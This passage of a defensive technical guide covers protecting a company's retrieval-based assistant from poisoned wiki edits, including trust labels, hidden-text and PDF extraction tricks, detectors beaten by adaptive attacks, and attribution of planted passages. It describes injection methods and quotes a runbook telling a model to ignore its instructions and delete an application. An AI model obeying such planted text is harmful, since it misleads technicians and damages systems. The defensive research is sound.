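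When Xiao also altered the official records, the agents refused 93–100% of the tasks. Refusing was correct given what the records then contained, but it shows that such checking depends completely on the records. The tags were part of the experiment's setup, so the study does not show how a company could authenticate them.

A company can avoid the problem of imitation by storing source identity in ordinary software outside the prompt. Text in a wiki page cannot change the stored identity, and the software can act on it even if the model follows the planted instructions.

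### Labels that the software enforces

An integrity label records how much the software trusts a piece of data. The software carries the label over to anything it computes from that data, and it trusts a result no more than the least trusted input. This rule is the later, less strict variant of Biba's model.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system that applies this rule to agents. Each label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people allowed to read the data and t is its trust level, with "suspicious" below "trusted". The label of a session combines the labels of everything that has entered it:

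(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

Data combined from two sources may go only to people who were allowed to read both, and it takes the lower of the two trust levels.

Suppose a technician asks the assistant to restart the monitoring service for a pump, following the steps on the wiki. The request is trusted, and Ana, Ben and Carla may read the session. The wiki page is also open to Dev. The outcome depends on which version the search returns:

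| Text entering the session | Its label | Session label afterwards | Restart, which requires "trusted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 41, approved | ({Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev}, trusted) | ({Ana, Ben, Carla}, trusted) | Allowed |
| Version 42, not approved | ({Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev}, suspicious) | ({Ana, Ben, Carla}, suspicious) | Blocked |

The software blocks the second restart whatever the model has concluded from the page. Reading approved pages afterwards does not lift the block, because the minimum of "suspicious" and "trusted" is still "suspicious". If the assistant also reads an incident report that only Ana and Ben may see, only those two may receive its findings, so it can no longer send them to Carla.

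Some tools read and act in a single step. A tool might open the maintenance page and immediately restart the service. The session is still trusted when the model calls this tool, so a check of the current label would let the call through. APPA therefore checks the label that the session would have after the call,

c = L ∧ d,

where L is the session's current label and d is the label that the operator has declared for the tool's output. If the tool reads pages that anyone can edit, d is suspicious and the software blocks the call before anything happens. APPA checks again when the result arrives, because the actual output may be less trusted than the operator declared. This second check cannot undo a restart, but it can keep the text out of the session. If nobody has declared a label for a tool, its output counts as unknown, and the software blocks any sensitive action that depends on it until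 a registered check has assigned a label.

The label has to cover all the text the model received, not only the passages it cites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from material that merely influenced it. In He's test with an unregistered amendment, the manifest filter withheld the amendment's chunks, but the amendment's wording still reached the prompt through the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. A label computed only from the cited passages could miss text that arrives this way.

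### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

If every page enters the model's prompt, one suspicious page makes the whole session less trusted. The CaMeL and FIDES designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the prompt of the model that makes decisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that both use two models. The planner decides which tools to call, and a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. The software stores untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool or to the quarantined model without seeing their contents.

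CaMeL and FIDES differ when the next step depends on what the text contains. In CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted text arrives, and the results cannot change that program. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against rules for each tool. In FIDES, the planner may read a variable's contents, but doing so lowers the trust level of its session and restricts what it can do next.

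Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extend this approach to agents that reuse results from earlier requests. For each request, SPA works as follows:

1. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
2. The software computes the label of every step and rejects the plan if a step would break a rule.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan without adding or reordering steps.
4. The software stores the results with their labels.

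A quarantined model may summarise a page as one of the steps. Its output takes the combined label of its inputs, so a summary of a suspicious page is also labelled suspicious, even if it looks harmless. The label stays attached if the assistant retrieves the summary the next day. The planner sees only its own description of the stored result, written before the text arrived. An attacker who edits the page therefore cannot change this description, though they can influence the titles and keywords that indexing software generates from a chunk.

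SPA also tracks how sources affect decisions. If a plan restarts the service only when the wiki page reports a fault, the restart depends on the page even though no text from it enters the command. SPA therefore gives every step in that branch the page's lower trust level.

The following results come from each system's own designers. AgentDojo is a public benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. Girrens and Wang also split its tasks into linked requests. Bench-Corp is a set of 20 company workflows from the APPA paper.

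| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks without label checks | Successful attacks with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 90–92.5% | 88–90% | 30–39.5% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, SPA's label checks prevented only four successful attacks in 949 runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. With labels, about 53% of the runs stopped at the check, typically because a plan passed untrusted text to a tool that required trusted input. The labels had few attacks to stop because the planner fixed its actions before reading anything. They would matter more against an attacker who plants a false value, such as a bank account number, for a legitimate plan to use.

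APPA lost far fewer tasks, but its designers wrote both the benchmark and the protective policy. On another team's benchmark, APPA completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 protected runs on the two benchmarks. If the runs were independent, the true attack success rate would be below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. But the runs repeated only 44 task designs, so the uncertainty is much larger.

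Kravchenko and colleagues also tested two FIDES configurations of their own, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of the Bench-Corp runs. The policies in those configurations left out several rules that the tasks required, such as restrictions on exact recipients. The comparison therefore shows that an incomplete policy leaves gaps, but it provides little evidence about FIDES itself.

### Possible editors or an approved version

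The arithmetic starts with a label for each page, and the simplest way to choose it is by who could have edited the page. This requires only a permissions list, so it also works for sources that keep no history. But 200 people can edit the company's wiki, and if the company does not trust all of them to restart the service, every page counts as suspicious, including version 41.

Labelling a page by the author of its latest version is more permissive, but it fails twice in the example. Version 42 appears under the name of a trusted employee. Version 43 really does come from an honest colleague, although it still contains the attacker's instructions. A label for an unapproved version should therefore depend on the version it started from:

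t(version n) = min[t(version n − 1), t(editor)].

Even this formula would trust version 42 if it trusted the hijacked account. The company can prevent that by treating every unapproved edit as suspicious and letting only an approval of the full text restore trust. The three methods then give these labels:

| Version | By possible editors | By latest author | By approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Suspicious | Trusted | Trusted |
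| 42 | Suspicious | Trusted | Suspicious |
| 43 | Suspicious | Trusted | Suspicious |

Approval is the only method here that distinguishes version 41 from the other two versions. It needs reliable version records and the pinning scheme, because otherwise the software could attach version 41's label to version 42's text.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's long-term memory. Text from tools, files or websites stays untrusted until a user or a checking model confirms it, and the confirmation covers only that exact text and one named tool. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests on a benchmark of delayed memory attacks.

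Limiting a confirmation to one tool would also be useful on the wiki. A reviewer who checked the pressure limits in version 41 may never have considered whether the assistant should restart a service because of that page, so the company could record separately whether the assistant may quote a page and whether it may act on it. But PerMIT's confirmations are not tied to a task or a time. Once someone has confirmed a service's name for the restart tool, the agent can use that name again later, when a restart might be dangerous.

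### When labels block too much

A session's trust level can fall but never rise, so a long session may end up unable to do anything useful. If 95% of the chunks in an index come from approved text and a search returns 20 of them independently, the chance that all 20 are trusted is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Restarts would be blocked in the other 64% of sessions. Even with 99% approved, about 18% of sessions would lose their trusted status.

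Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of less predictable tasks, on which CaMeL completed none. Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair to labels, because in practice many agents without labels ask a person to approve every consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only about actions that the rules do not already allow. Even a basic label system reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

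They also built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES that takes the rules into account when it plans. It can ask the user to endorse a text, which makes the text trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. However, if a user endorses a page without noticing planted instructions, all of them become trusted at once. Approving version 41 is also an endorsement, but the company does it in advance, with a reviewer who has time to read the page.

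APPA offers two other ways around a block. A person or a fixed rule can approve one exact call, which leaves the session's trust level unchanged. The agent can also open a separate session to read a suspicious page. That session returns only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity from a short list, and the page's text never enters the main session. With one model, removing the separate sessions lowered task completion on Bench-Corp from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the software's suggestions for resolving a block lowered it to 35%. No attacks succeeded in either case.

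The fixed format limits what an attacker can send, but a planted instruction could still cause the separate session to choose the wrong severity from the list. So the company has to decide for each field whether the main session may treat the value as trusted.

The easiest solution for the wiki is to search only approved text in any session that can restart services or send messages. Sessions that only answer questions could search more widely.

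### Hijacked approvers and false answers

Labels based on approval fail if the attacker controls an approver's account, because the software then marks the planted text as trusted. Requiring more approvers makes this harder. In the shared version of PerMIT, a text becomes trusted for everyone only after a set number of different users or agents have confirmed it, so the attacker must control that many accounts or deceive their owners.

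The company can also limit the actions that a trusted page can cause. Under PerMIT's rule for sensitive tools, each value in a command must match something that the user typed or that someone has confirmed for that tool. If the technician typed the name of the pump's monitoring service, a malicious page could not redirect the restart to a different service that nobody had confirmed. The page could still cause the assistant to restart that service at the wrong time. For the most damaging actions, the company may want a person to approve each call, regardless of the label.

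Rules about tools also don't prevent harm from the answer itself. If version 42 contained a false pressure limit, the assistant could repeat it without calling any tool, and the technician might act on it. The wording of the answer gives little warning. In tests by He, planting false values in the building guidance reduced the accuracy of the answers by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

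The software can treat the user's screen as another destination with its own minimum trust level. SPA replaces any item below that level with a marker and shows the rest. Restricting what reaches the user can greatly reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In APPA's memory-poisoning tests with normal prompts, the agents completed 71 of 150 tasks. A FIDES configuration that let remembered text reach the user unchecked completed all 150, but 103 of 150 attacks succeeded when the prompt encouraged agents to follow embedded instructions.

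A less restrictive option is to show the answer with a notice that some of its text came from an unapproved edit. The chat window should generate this notice from the session's label and display it outside the area where the model writes, so planted instructions cannot remove it or produce a convincing copy. The notice would warn a technician about version 42, but not about a wrong limit that an approver had accepted. Jiang and colleagues point out that trust in these systems refers to where a text came from and who authorised it, not to whether it is correct.

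## Reviewing edits for hidden or harmful instructions

Second-person approval, pinning and trust labels all fail if a reviewer approves an edit without noticing what it contains. A careful review has five steps:

1. Software compares the submitted version with the last approved one.
2. It extracts the text of both versions exactly as the indexing pipeline would, and compares the results.
3. Automatic checks screen the changed text.
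4. A person reads the riskiest edits.
5. The approval records the hash of the text that the person read.

Reviewing only the differences keeps the work manageable, because someone who has approved a long maintenance page later reads only the two sentences that changed. An attacker could exploit this by spreading an instruction over several edits that each look harmless. The software should therefore show each change with the rest of its chunk, since the model receives them together. It should also repeat the comparison when the company upgrades its parser or somebody edits a shared template, because either can change the model's input without any edit to the page.

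### Text that the page does not show

People usually check a page as it appears on screen, but the model receives text extracted from the underlying file. On a wiki, the simplest example of hidden text is an HTML comment, which the browser does not display but some parsers pass on. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists other ways to hide text, including matching its colour to the background, making it too small to notice and placing it behind an image.

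Attackers already hide instructions for the recipient's AI assistant in phishing emails, according to an analysis by the security company Barracuda that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Barracuda often saw attackers hide instructions in HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, encoded data and zero-width characters. It recommends removing hidden elements before text reaches an AI system. It did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

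PDFs allow subtler differences. As Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain, a PDF can specify what a character looks like separately from which letter it represents. This helps with searching and accessibility, but the PDF standard does not require the two to agree. A page can therefore display "SAFE" while a program extracts "FRAUD", even though the page contains no hidden text. Liu and Ming identified 25 ways in which the visible page and the extracted text can differ, in four groups:

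- The file declares replacement text for words that are visible on the page.
- The file contains text that the page does not show.
- The program reads columns or fragments in a different order from a person.
- Font information is missing or damaged, so the program recovers the wrong characters.

They tested these gaps on 16 PDF-processing systems and seven commercial AI services. Every gap affected at least one processing system, and each service was exposed to 12 to 21 of them. The result depended mainly on the software that prepared the document, so the same model could receive different text through a web chat and an API. The planted text was harmless claims, so the tests show what text can reach a model but not whether the model would follow an instruction in it.

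A reviewer needs to see the output of the parser that the company's own pipeline uses. Software can also read an image of the page with character recognition and flag any differences from the extracted text. This comparison does not depend on how an attacker hid the text, a property that *PhantomLint* describes as essential, but recognition errors would cause some false alarms.

Hidden text can look like ordinary content. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two versions of an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex. The first version had five problems and an optional challenge. The second looked identical, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation, and stranger requests, such as one for the assistant to identify its provider and version. Each assistant received each version in a new session,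 with the same request for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when given the second version, and neither added one when given the first.

Claude solved the sixth problem but noted on its answer sheet that it was not on the printed page. Codex solved it too, although it wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content rather than instructions. Neither assistant visibly complied with the stranger requests. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment cannot give a failure rate, and he did not control how the assistants processed the PDFs. Still, the hidden problem added to their work, and it contained nothing that a filter for malicious commands would recognise. An attacker could do the same on the maintenance page by adding one step to a repair procedure.

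Automatic screening also works better with access to the original file. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a trained detector, missed many of them when given only the extracted text. Another detector also used clues from the file, such as text placed outside the page. It correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set in which every malicious PDF had a harmless counterpart made from the same original.

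A third, text-only model achieved perfect scores, but further checks suggested it relied on accidental clues in the dataset. Thienpreecha and Subramanian caution that even their better detector may not work on real documents or unfamiliar hiding methods. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) similarly reports that detection and false-alarm rates for web pages vary with which view of the page a detector examines.

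### Fixed patterns

The simplest screening software looks for fixed patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tested such a guard in a setting much like the company's wiki. Their system diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines. It gives a language model evidence such as error logs, along with runbooks (written procedures for handling faults). The attacker can edit the wiki or repository that supplies the runbooks but cannot access the machine that runs the model.

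The researchers caused four kinds of fault five times each on a live test system and analysed each case in five configurations, for a total of 100 analyses. One runbook included a command for the model to ignore its previous instructions and delete the part of the system that contained the application. The guard rejected this runbook in all 80 analyses where it was on. In the 20 where it was off, the runbook reached the model every time, but the model never recommended the deletion.

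The test therefore does not show that the guard was needed, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the model gave more weight to concrete evidence of the fault than to a runbook that contradicted it. Turning off the guard also made little difference to diagnostic accuracy, which was 85% without it and 90% with it.

Neither result is much evidence about other attacks. The guard checked the same file against the same patterns 80 times, so the 80 rejections do not measure how many different attacks it would catch. The patterns closely matched the runbook's blatant wording, and the researchers expect that a version presenting the deletion as standard practice would have passed.

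The 20 unguarded analyses do not prove that the model is safe either. Even if they were independent, the true rate of following this runbook could be as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. All 20 used the same wording and model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The scoring counted only recommendations to delete, so it would have missed subtler effects on the advice.

Patel and colleagues still recommend the guard as an extra layer because it adds almost no overhead and does not depend on the model's judgement. On the company's wiki, it would stop a careless attacker, but it might also flag legitimate repair steps such as "ignore the previous reading".

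### Trained detectors and adaptive attackers

A trained detector learns from examples of attacks and ordinary text, so it can recognise wordings that nobody has listed. Developers often report excellent results, but mostly against fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to the defence. Some defences were for direct attacks by a user, and others were for prompt injection. The automated attacks generated a text, tested it against the defence, and refined the most promising attempts.

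Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of them, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table shows results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text as data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
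| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On the fixed attacks in the same benchmark, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. In a subset of scenarios used to compare human attackers with the automated search, the humans collectively broke every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

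Many texts that the detectors missed did not look harmful. Some resembled routine company policy, and the detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless texts. This problem is worse on a maintenance wiki, which contains many legitimate instructions. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

In the automated detector tests, the attack received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a wiki editor may not see. A company can hide these scores, limit repeated submissions and investigate an account whose edits the detector keeps rejecting. These measures help less if the detector is publicly available, because the attacker can practise on a private copy.

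Other research mostly supports these findings. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a test in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) finds a structural weakness in detectors that give a model a small test task and check whether the suspect text distracts it. According to He, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the author of the LightRAG thesis), existing defences recognise particular attack patterns when they should check whether each embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task.

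Newer models are more resistant but still vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest number of queries tested. Limiting an attacker's attempts therefore helps, even with a strong model.

There is less agreement about what would work better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for signals that an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. The only one that worked used ordinary software to check the model's answers, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But those attacks tried to extract secrets from the prompt, and software can search an answer for a known secret more easily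 than for a bad repair step. Rules that restrict an agent's actions, like CaMeL's, also lack strong adaptive tests, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

### Comparing passages when a search returns them

Some defences check passages after a search, by comparing them with each other or with what a model already knows. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks intended for planted facts:

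1. A second embedding model represents the 50 retrieved passages as vectors. The software sorts these into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. The software discards passages whose opening words closely repeat the user's question, as they do in the PoisonedRAG attack.
3. A language model answers the question from memory, and the software drops passages that strongly contradict its answer.

By default, the third check runs only when the first two disagree. On three standard question sets, TRIS reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 67% to 3%, from 87% to 14% and from 64% to 4%. Most of the improvement came from the second check, which alone reduced the rate to 4% on the first question set.

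An attacker can avoid the second check by paraphrasing the question instead of copying it. In tests of this attack, the second check removed almost nothing, and without the third check the attack succeeded 32% of the time on the first question set. Always running the third check reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The third check can also discard good evidence. On HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several passages, the original attack succeeded 31% of the time when all three checks always ran, compared with 12% when only the first two ran.

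These checks suit the company's wiki poorly. An edited page already matches technicians' questions, so the attacker has no reason to copy a question. Public models have no information about the company's own pressure limits, so the third check would have nothing to compare them with. When Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events the model had no information on, the third check gave no verdict on any of them. The clustering also needs many passages, and when only five were retrieved per question, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

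Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, designed a knowledge corruption attack to evade such checks. The attack mixes false claims with harmless text, leaves out the user's question, and changes some words to keep the planted documents' vectors from clustering tightly. The researchers planted ten documents per question and tested seven defences. On HotpotQA, the attack's average success rate was 61.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

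On two other question sets, tested with open-weight models, CamoDocs averaged about 25% to 35%, compared with 42% to 46% for PoisonedRAG. So CamoDocs is not always the stronger attack, but it is much harder to catch by looking for copied questions.

TrustRAG was the most effective defence against CamoDocs. It removes suspiciously tight clusters of passages and passages that conflict with the model's own knowledge. This reduces accuracy when the model has to rely on the documents. On NeoQA, a question set about fictional events, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents even though none had been planted, and correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A model would rely on a company's private documents in a similar way.

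A person reviewing the edit might do better here. In the example published by Jung and colleagues, the altered words look out of place even after a step that makes them more readable. For a changed pressure limit, a reviewer can also check an independent source, such as the manufacturer's manual.

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) addresses planted instructions rather than false facts. It divides the retrieved text into short passages and keeps those that are relevant to the question and similar to each other, without trying to detect attacks. On long documents, fixed attacks succeeded at most 3.31% of the time, but an attacker who knew the method and its settings succeeded 23.2% of the time. MINE works best when the planted instruction is off topic, so a false repair step for the pump in question could pass easily.

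### Deciding which edits a person reads

Even if nobody tries to evade a detector, most of its alerts may be false because malicious edits are rare. Suppose that a company larger than the one in the example receives 500 edits a day, of which one in 10,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious edits and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The probability that an alert is real is

P(malicious | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0047,

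or about 0.5%. The detector produces about 10 alerts a day, and a reviewer sees about 210 false alarms for every real attack. After weeks of false alarms, the reviewer may start to approve edits without reading them carefully. A detector that caught every malicious edit would hardly help, since the share of real alerts would still be about 0.5%. Reducing false alarms from 2% to 1% would nearly double it.

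The company can also choose edits by the harm they could cause. Suppose that 10% of edits affect high-consequence pages, such as those with pressure limits or steps that the assistant can carry out, and that 80% of malicious edits target these pages. If each review takes five minutes, the company has these options:

| What a person reads | Edits per day | Time per day | Malicious edits seen if the detector catches 95% | Malicious edits seen if it catches 10% |
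|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 500 | 41 h 40 min | 100% | 100% |
| All alerts | 10 | 50 min | 95% | 10% |
| Alerts on high-consequence pages | 1 | 5 min | 76% | 8% |
| Every edit to high-consequence pages | 50 | 4 h 10 min | 80% | 80% |
| Every edit to high-consequence pages, and alerts elsewhere | 59 | 4 h 55 min | 99% | 82% |

The last column represents an adaptive attacker who evades the detector 90% of the time, roughly the rate in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Reading only alerts takes little time but is nearly useless against this attacker. Reading every edit to high-consequence pages takes a tenth of the time needed to read all edits and does not depend on the detector.

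An attacker who learns about this policy could edit other pages instead. The company therefore has to classify pages by what they can influence, not just by their topic. If a search about pumps can return a page about the staff canteen, someone could plant a false pressure limit there. Keeping unreviewed pages out of searches that support repairs would prevent this.

The table counts the malicious edits that reach a reviewer, who may still miss some of them. The review screen should show the changed text as the parser extracts it, with any invisible characters marked. It can also highlight new links and changed numbers. The reviewer can check whether each new sentence makes sense as advice to a technician and whether the editor had a reason to add it.

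Pinning should use the hash of the extracted text that the reviewer read. If the software stored only a hash of an image of the page, the approval could cover hidden instructions the reviewer never saw.

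## Finding the bad edit and restoring a trusted version

Review will miss some bad edits, and the first sign of one may be a strange answer. Suppose a technician reports on Wednesday at 16:00 that the assistant told him to visit an unfamiliar website. The company then has to trace the answer to a passage in the prompt, the passage to a wiki page, and the page to the version that first contained the bad text.

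### From the answer to a passage

An investigator can start with the sources the assistant cited, but an attacker can keep a malicious document off that list. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) planted a sales report containing false figures and an instruction not to cite it. Microsoft 365's Copilot repeated the figures without naming a source.

Citations can also be incomplete without an attack. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model ten passages and asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right passages. They then removed one passage at a time and regenerated the answer. By their measure, seven uncited passages influenced the output, while one of the two cited passages had comparatively little effect.

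This is a single worked example, and the influence score mostly measured changes in wording. It averaged 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any passage changed nearly all the words of the answer, whether or not the meaning changed. The example is still a reason to examine every passage in the prompt. To do that, the investigator needs the stored prompt, including any graph descriptions. Repeating the search on Wednesday might return different text, because version 43 has entered the index since Monday.

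Attribution methods score each passage by its influence on the answer. The simplest is to leave one passage out. If *Y* is the suspicious answer and *C* is the set of passages in the prompt, the influence of passage *i* is

P(Y | C) − P(Y | C without i).

Removing one passage at a time fails when two passages contain the same instruction, because the remaining one still produces the answer. Overlapping chunks could easily cause this on the wiki. Another method gives the model each passage alone and measures the probability of the answer, P(Y | i), but it can miss passages that work only in combination. Shapley values address both problems by averaging the effect of adding a passage to every possible combination of the others. With 20 passages there are more than a million combinations, so in practice the software tests a sample.

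Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use the model's attention weights instead. These numbers describe how strongly each token in the prompt feeds into each token of the answer. AttnTrace averages the weights of the five tokens in a passage that receive the most attention, because the weights of the other tokens are mostly noise. When several planted passages push towards the same answer, they also share the model's attention, which makes each look less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on *B* = 30 random subsets of the prompt, each containing 40% of the passages. The final score of passage *t* is

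α_t = (1/B) × Σ e_b(t),

where e_b(t) is its attention score in subset *b*, or zero if the subset leaves it out.

The researchers tested planted instructions in long texts of about 11,000 words, with the same instruction inserted in five places. For planted facts, they used 50 retrieved passages per question and the PoisonedRAG attack. Each method had to name five passages. The table shows the share of those that were malicious and the average time per answer on data-centre graphics processors:

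| Method | Correct, planted instructions | Time | Correct, planted facts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 22% | 2.2 s | 68% | 0.9 s |
| Leave one passage out | 17% | 192 s | 27% | 27 s |
| Test each passage alone | 94% | 4.2 s | 77% | 2.1 s |
| Shapley values | 68% | 456 s | 75% | 146 s |
| TracLLM, which combines the three scores above | 94% | 404 s | 80% | 135 s |
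| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 s | 95% | 8 s |

For planted instructions, testing each passage alone was almost as accurate as AttnTrace and took a fifth of the time. A company could try this first and use AttnTrace if the result is unclear.

Providers of closed models do not reveal attention weights, so AttnTrace can use a small open model instead. When GPT-5 generated the answers, removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 60% to zero. But if the prompt contains only one bad passage, at least four of those five are harmless. An investigator can use the ranking to decide which passages to check first, but still has to read them.

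### Planted text outside the prompt

An attacker may have planted more text than the search returned for this question. Once the company removes the first bad passage, the search can return another. Two tracing systems therefore search the document collection as well.

RAGForensics comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It starts with a user's report of a question and a wrong answer:

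1. The search returns the *k* best passages for the question.
2. A language model judges whether each passage tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The software removes the flagged passages and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found *k* passages that the model considers clean.

This takes ten short model calls when *k* = 5 and five planted passages all rank first. In tests on three question sets, with both planted facts and planted instructions, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of clean passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones.

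The researchers also suggest that the operator check the diagnosis by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the error probably came from the model itself and not from an attack.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the answer. It proposes a replacement, RAGOrigin, which ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into batches of *k* passages. RAGOrigin answers the question from one batch at a time and stops once half of the batches tried so far have failed to produce the reported answer. If only the first batch produces it, RAGOrigin examines two batches, or ten passages when *k* = 5.

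RAGOrigin then gives each passage *u* a responsibility score,

RS(u) = [ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)] / 3.

ES is the passage's similarity to the question in the search index. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The software puts the three measures on a common scale, then sorts the passages into two clusters by score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

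The team tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks. They report high accuracy and little added computation. But RAGOrigin's design suits planted documents better than an edited wiki page. Legitimate text about the pump also matches questions about the pump, so two of the three measures may barely separate the attacker's sentences from the rest. The clustering also always produces a suspicious group, even if the collection contains no planted text.

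Both systems rely on users to report wrong answers honestly. If someone falsely reports a correct answer as wrong, RAGForensics might flag the legitimate pages that support it. The company should use these tools to find suspect pages and let a person decide which to remove.

### From the page to the first bad version

If each chunk includes a page identifier and a version number, the investigator can find the version that the assistant used, but the problem often began in an earlier one. On Wednesday, the suspicious chunk comes from version 43, whose author only added a phone number.

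A binary search finds the first bad version quickly. The investigator checks a version halfway through the history, then searches the earlier half if that version contains the planted text, or the later half if it doesn't. A page with *n* versions needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ checks, or six for 43 versions. But the method works only if the text stayed on the page once it had appeared. If an attacker added it, removed it after a synchronisation and added it again later, the search could miss the first addition.

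When the investigator knows the planted wording, software can search all 43 versions for it. This takes almost no time and finds every appearance. It is also more reliable than asking the assistant questions with each version in turn. If the model follows the planted instructions only 5% of the time, and the runs are independent, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once.

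An exact search misses earlier drafts with different wording, and it misses instructions that the attacker built up over several harmless-looking edits. A reviewer should also read the changes that led up to the first match, starting from the last approved version. If the wording appears in no version of the page, it may have come from a shared template, a generated description or a direct write to the index. If the suspicious passage contains only approved text, someone may have altered its vector.

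In the example, the search leads to version 42 and the hijacked account. The company then has to check everything else that this account did, because an attacker with access to one page probably had access to many. The check should begin at the earliest time when the attacker could have taken over the account, which may be weeks before version 42. It should cover these records:

- edits to other pages, templates and tickets
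- approvals that the account gave to other people's edits
- keys, access tokens or automatic jobs that it created
- other accounts that logged in from the same device or address

The account's real owner was probably making honest edits during the same period, so automatically reverting every edit from the account would destroy good work. The company should also search the whole collection for wording similar to the bad edit, since the attacker may have used a second account.

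### Restoring the page

Researchers have written much less about restoration than about attacks, as the survey by Xu and colleagues showed. The order below is based on how the retrieval pipeline works, not on a test that compared procedures.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy versions 41 to 43, their version records, the chunks and vectors, the graph descriptions and the assistant's logs to a store that the suspect account cannot change. Record the hash of each copy.
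2. **Stop serving the page.** Add a rule to the search software that discards every chunk from this page. The rule takes effect immediately and destroys nothing, so if copying the evidence would take hours, this step should come first.
3. **Revoke the account's access.** Change its password, end its open sessions and cancel its tokens. If the attacker had a signing key, revoke that too. Otherwise the attacker can save the text again during the cleanup.
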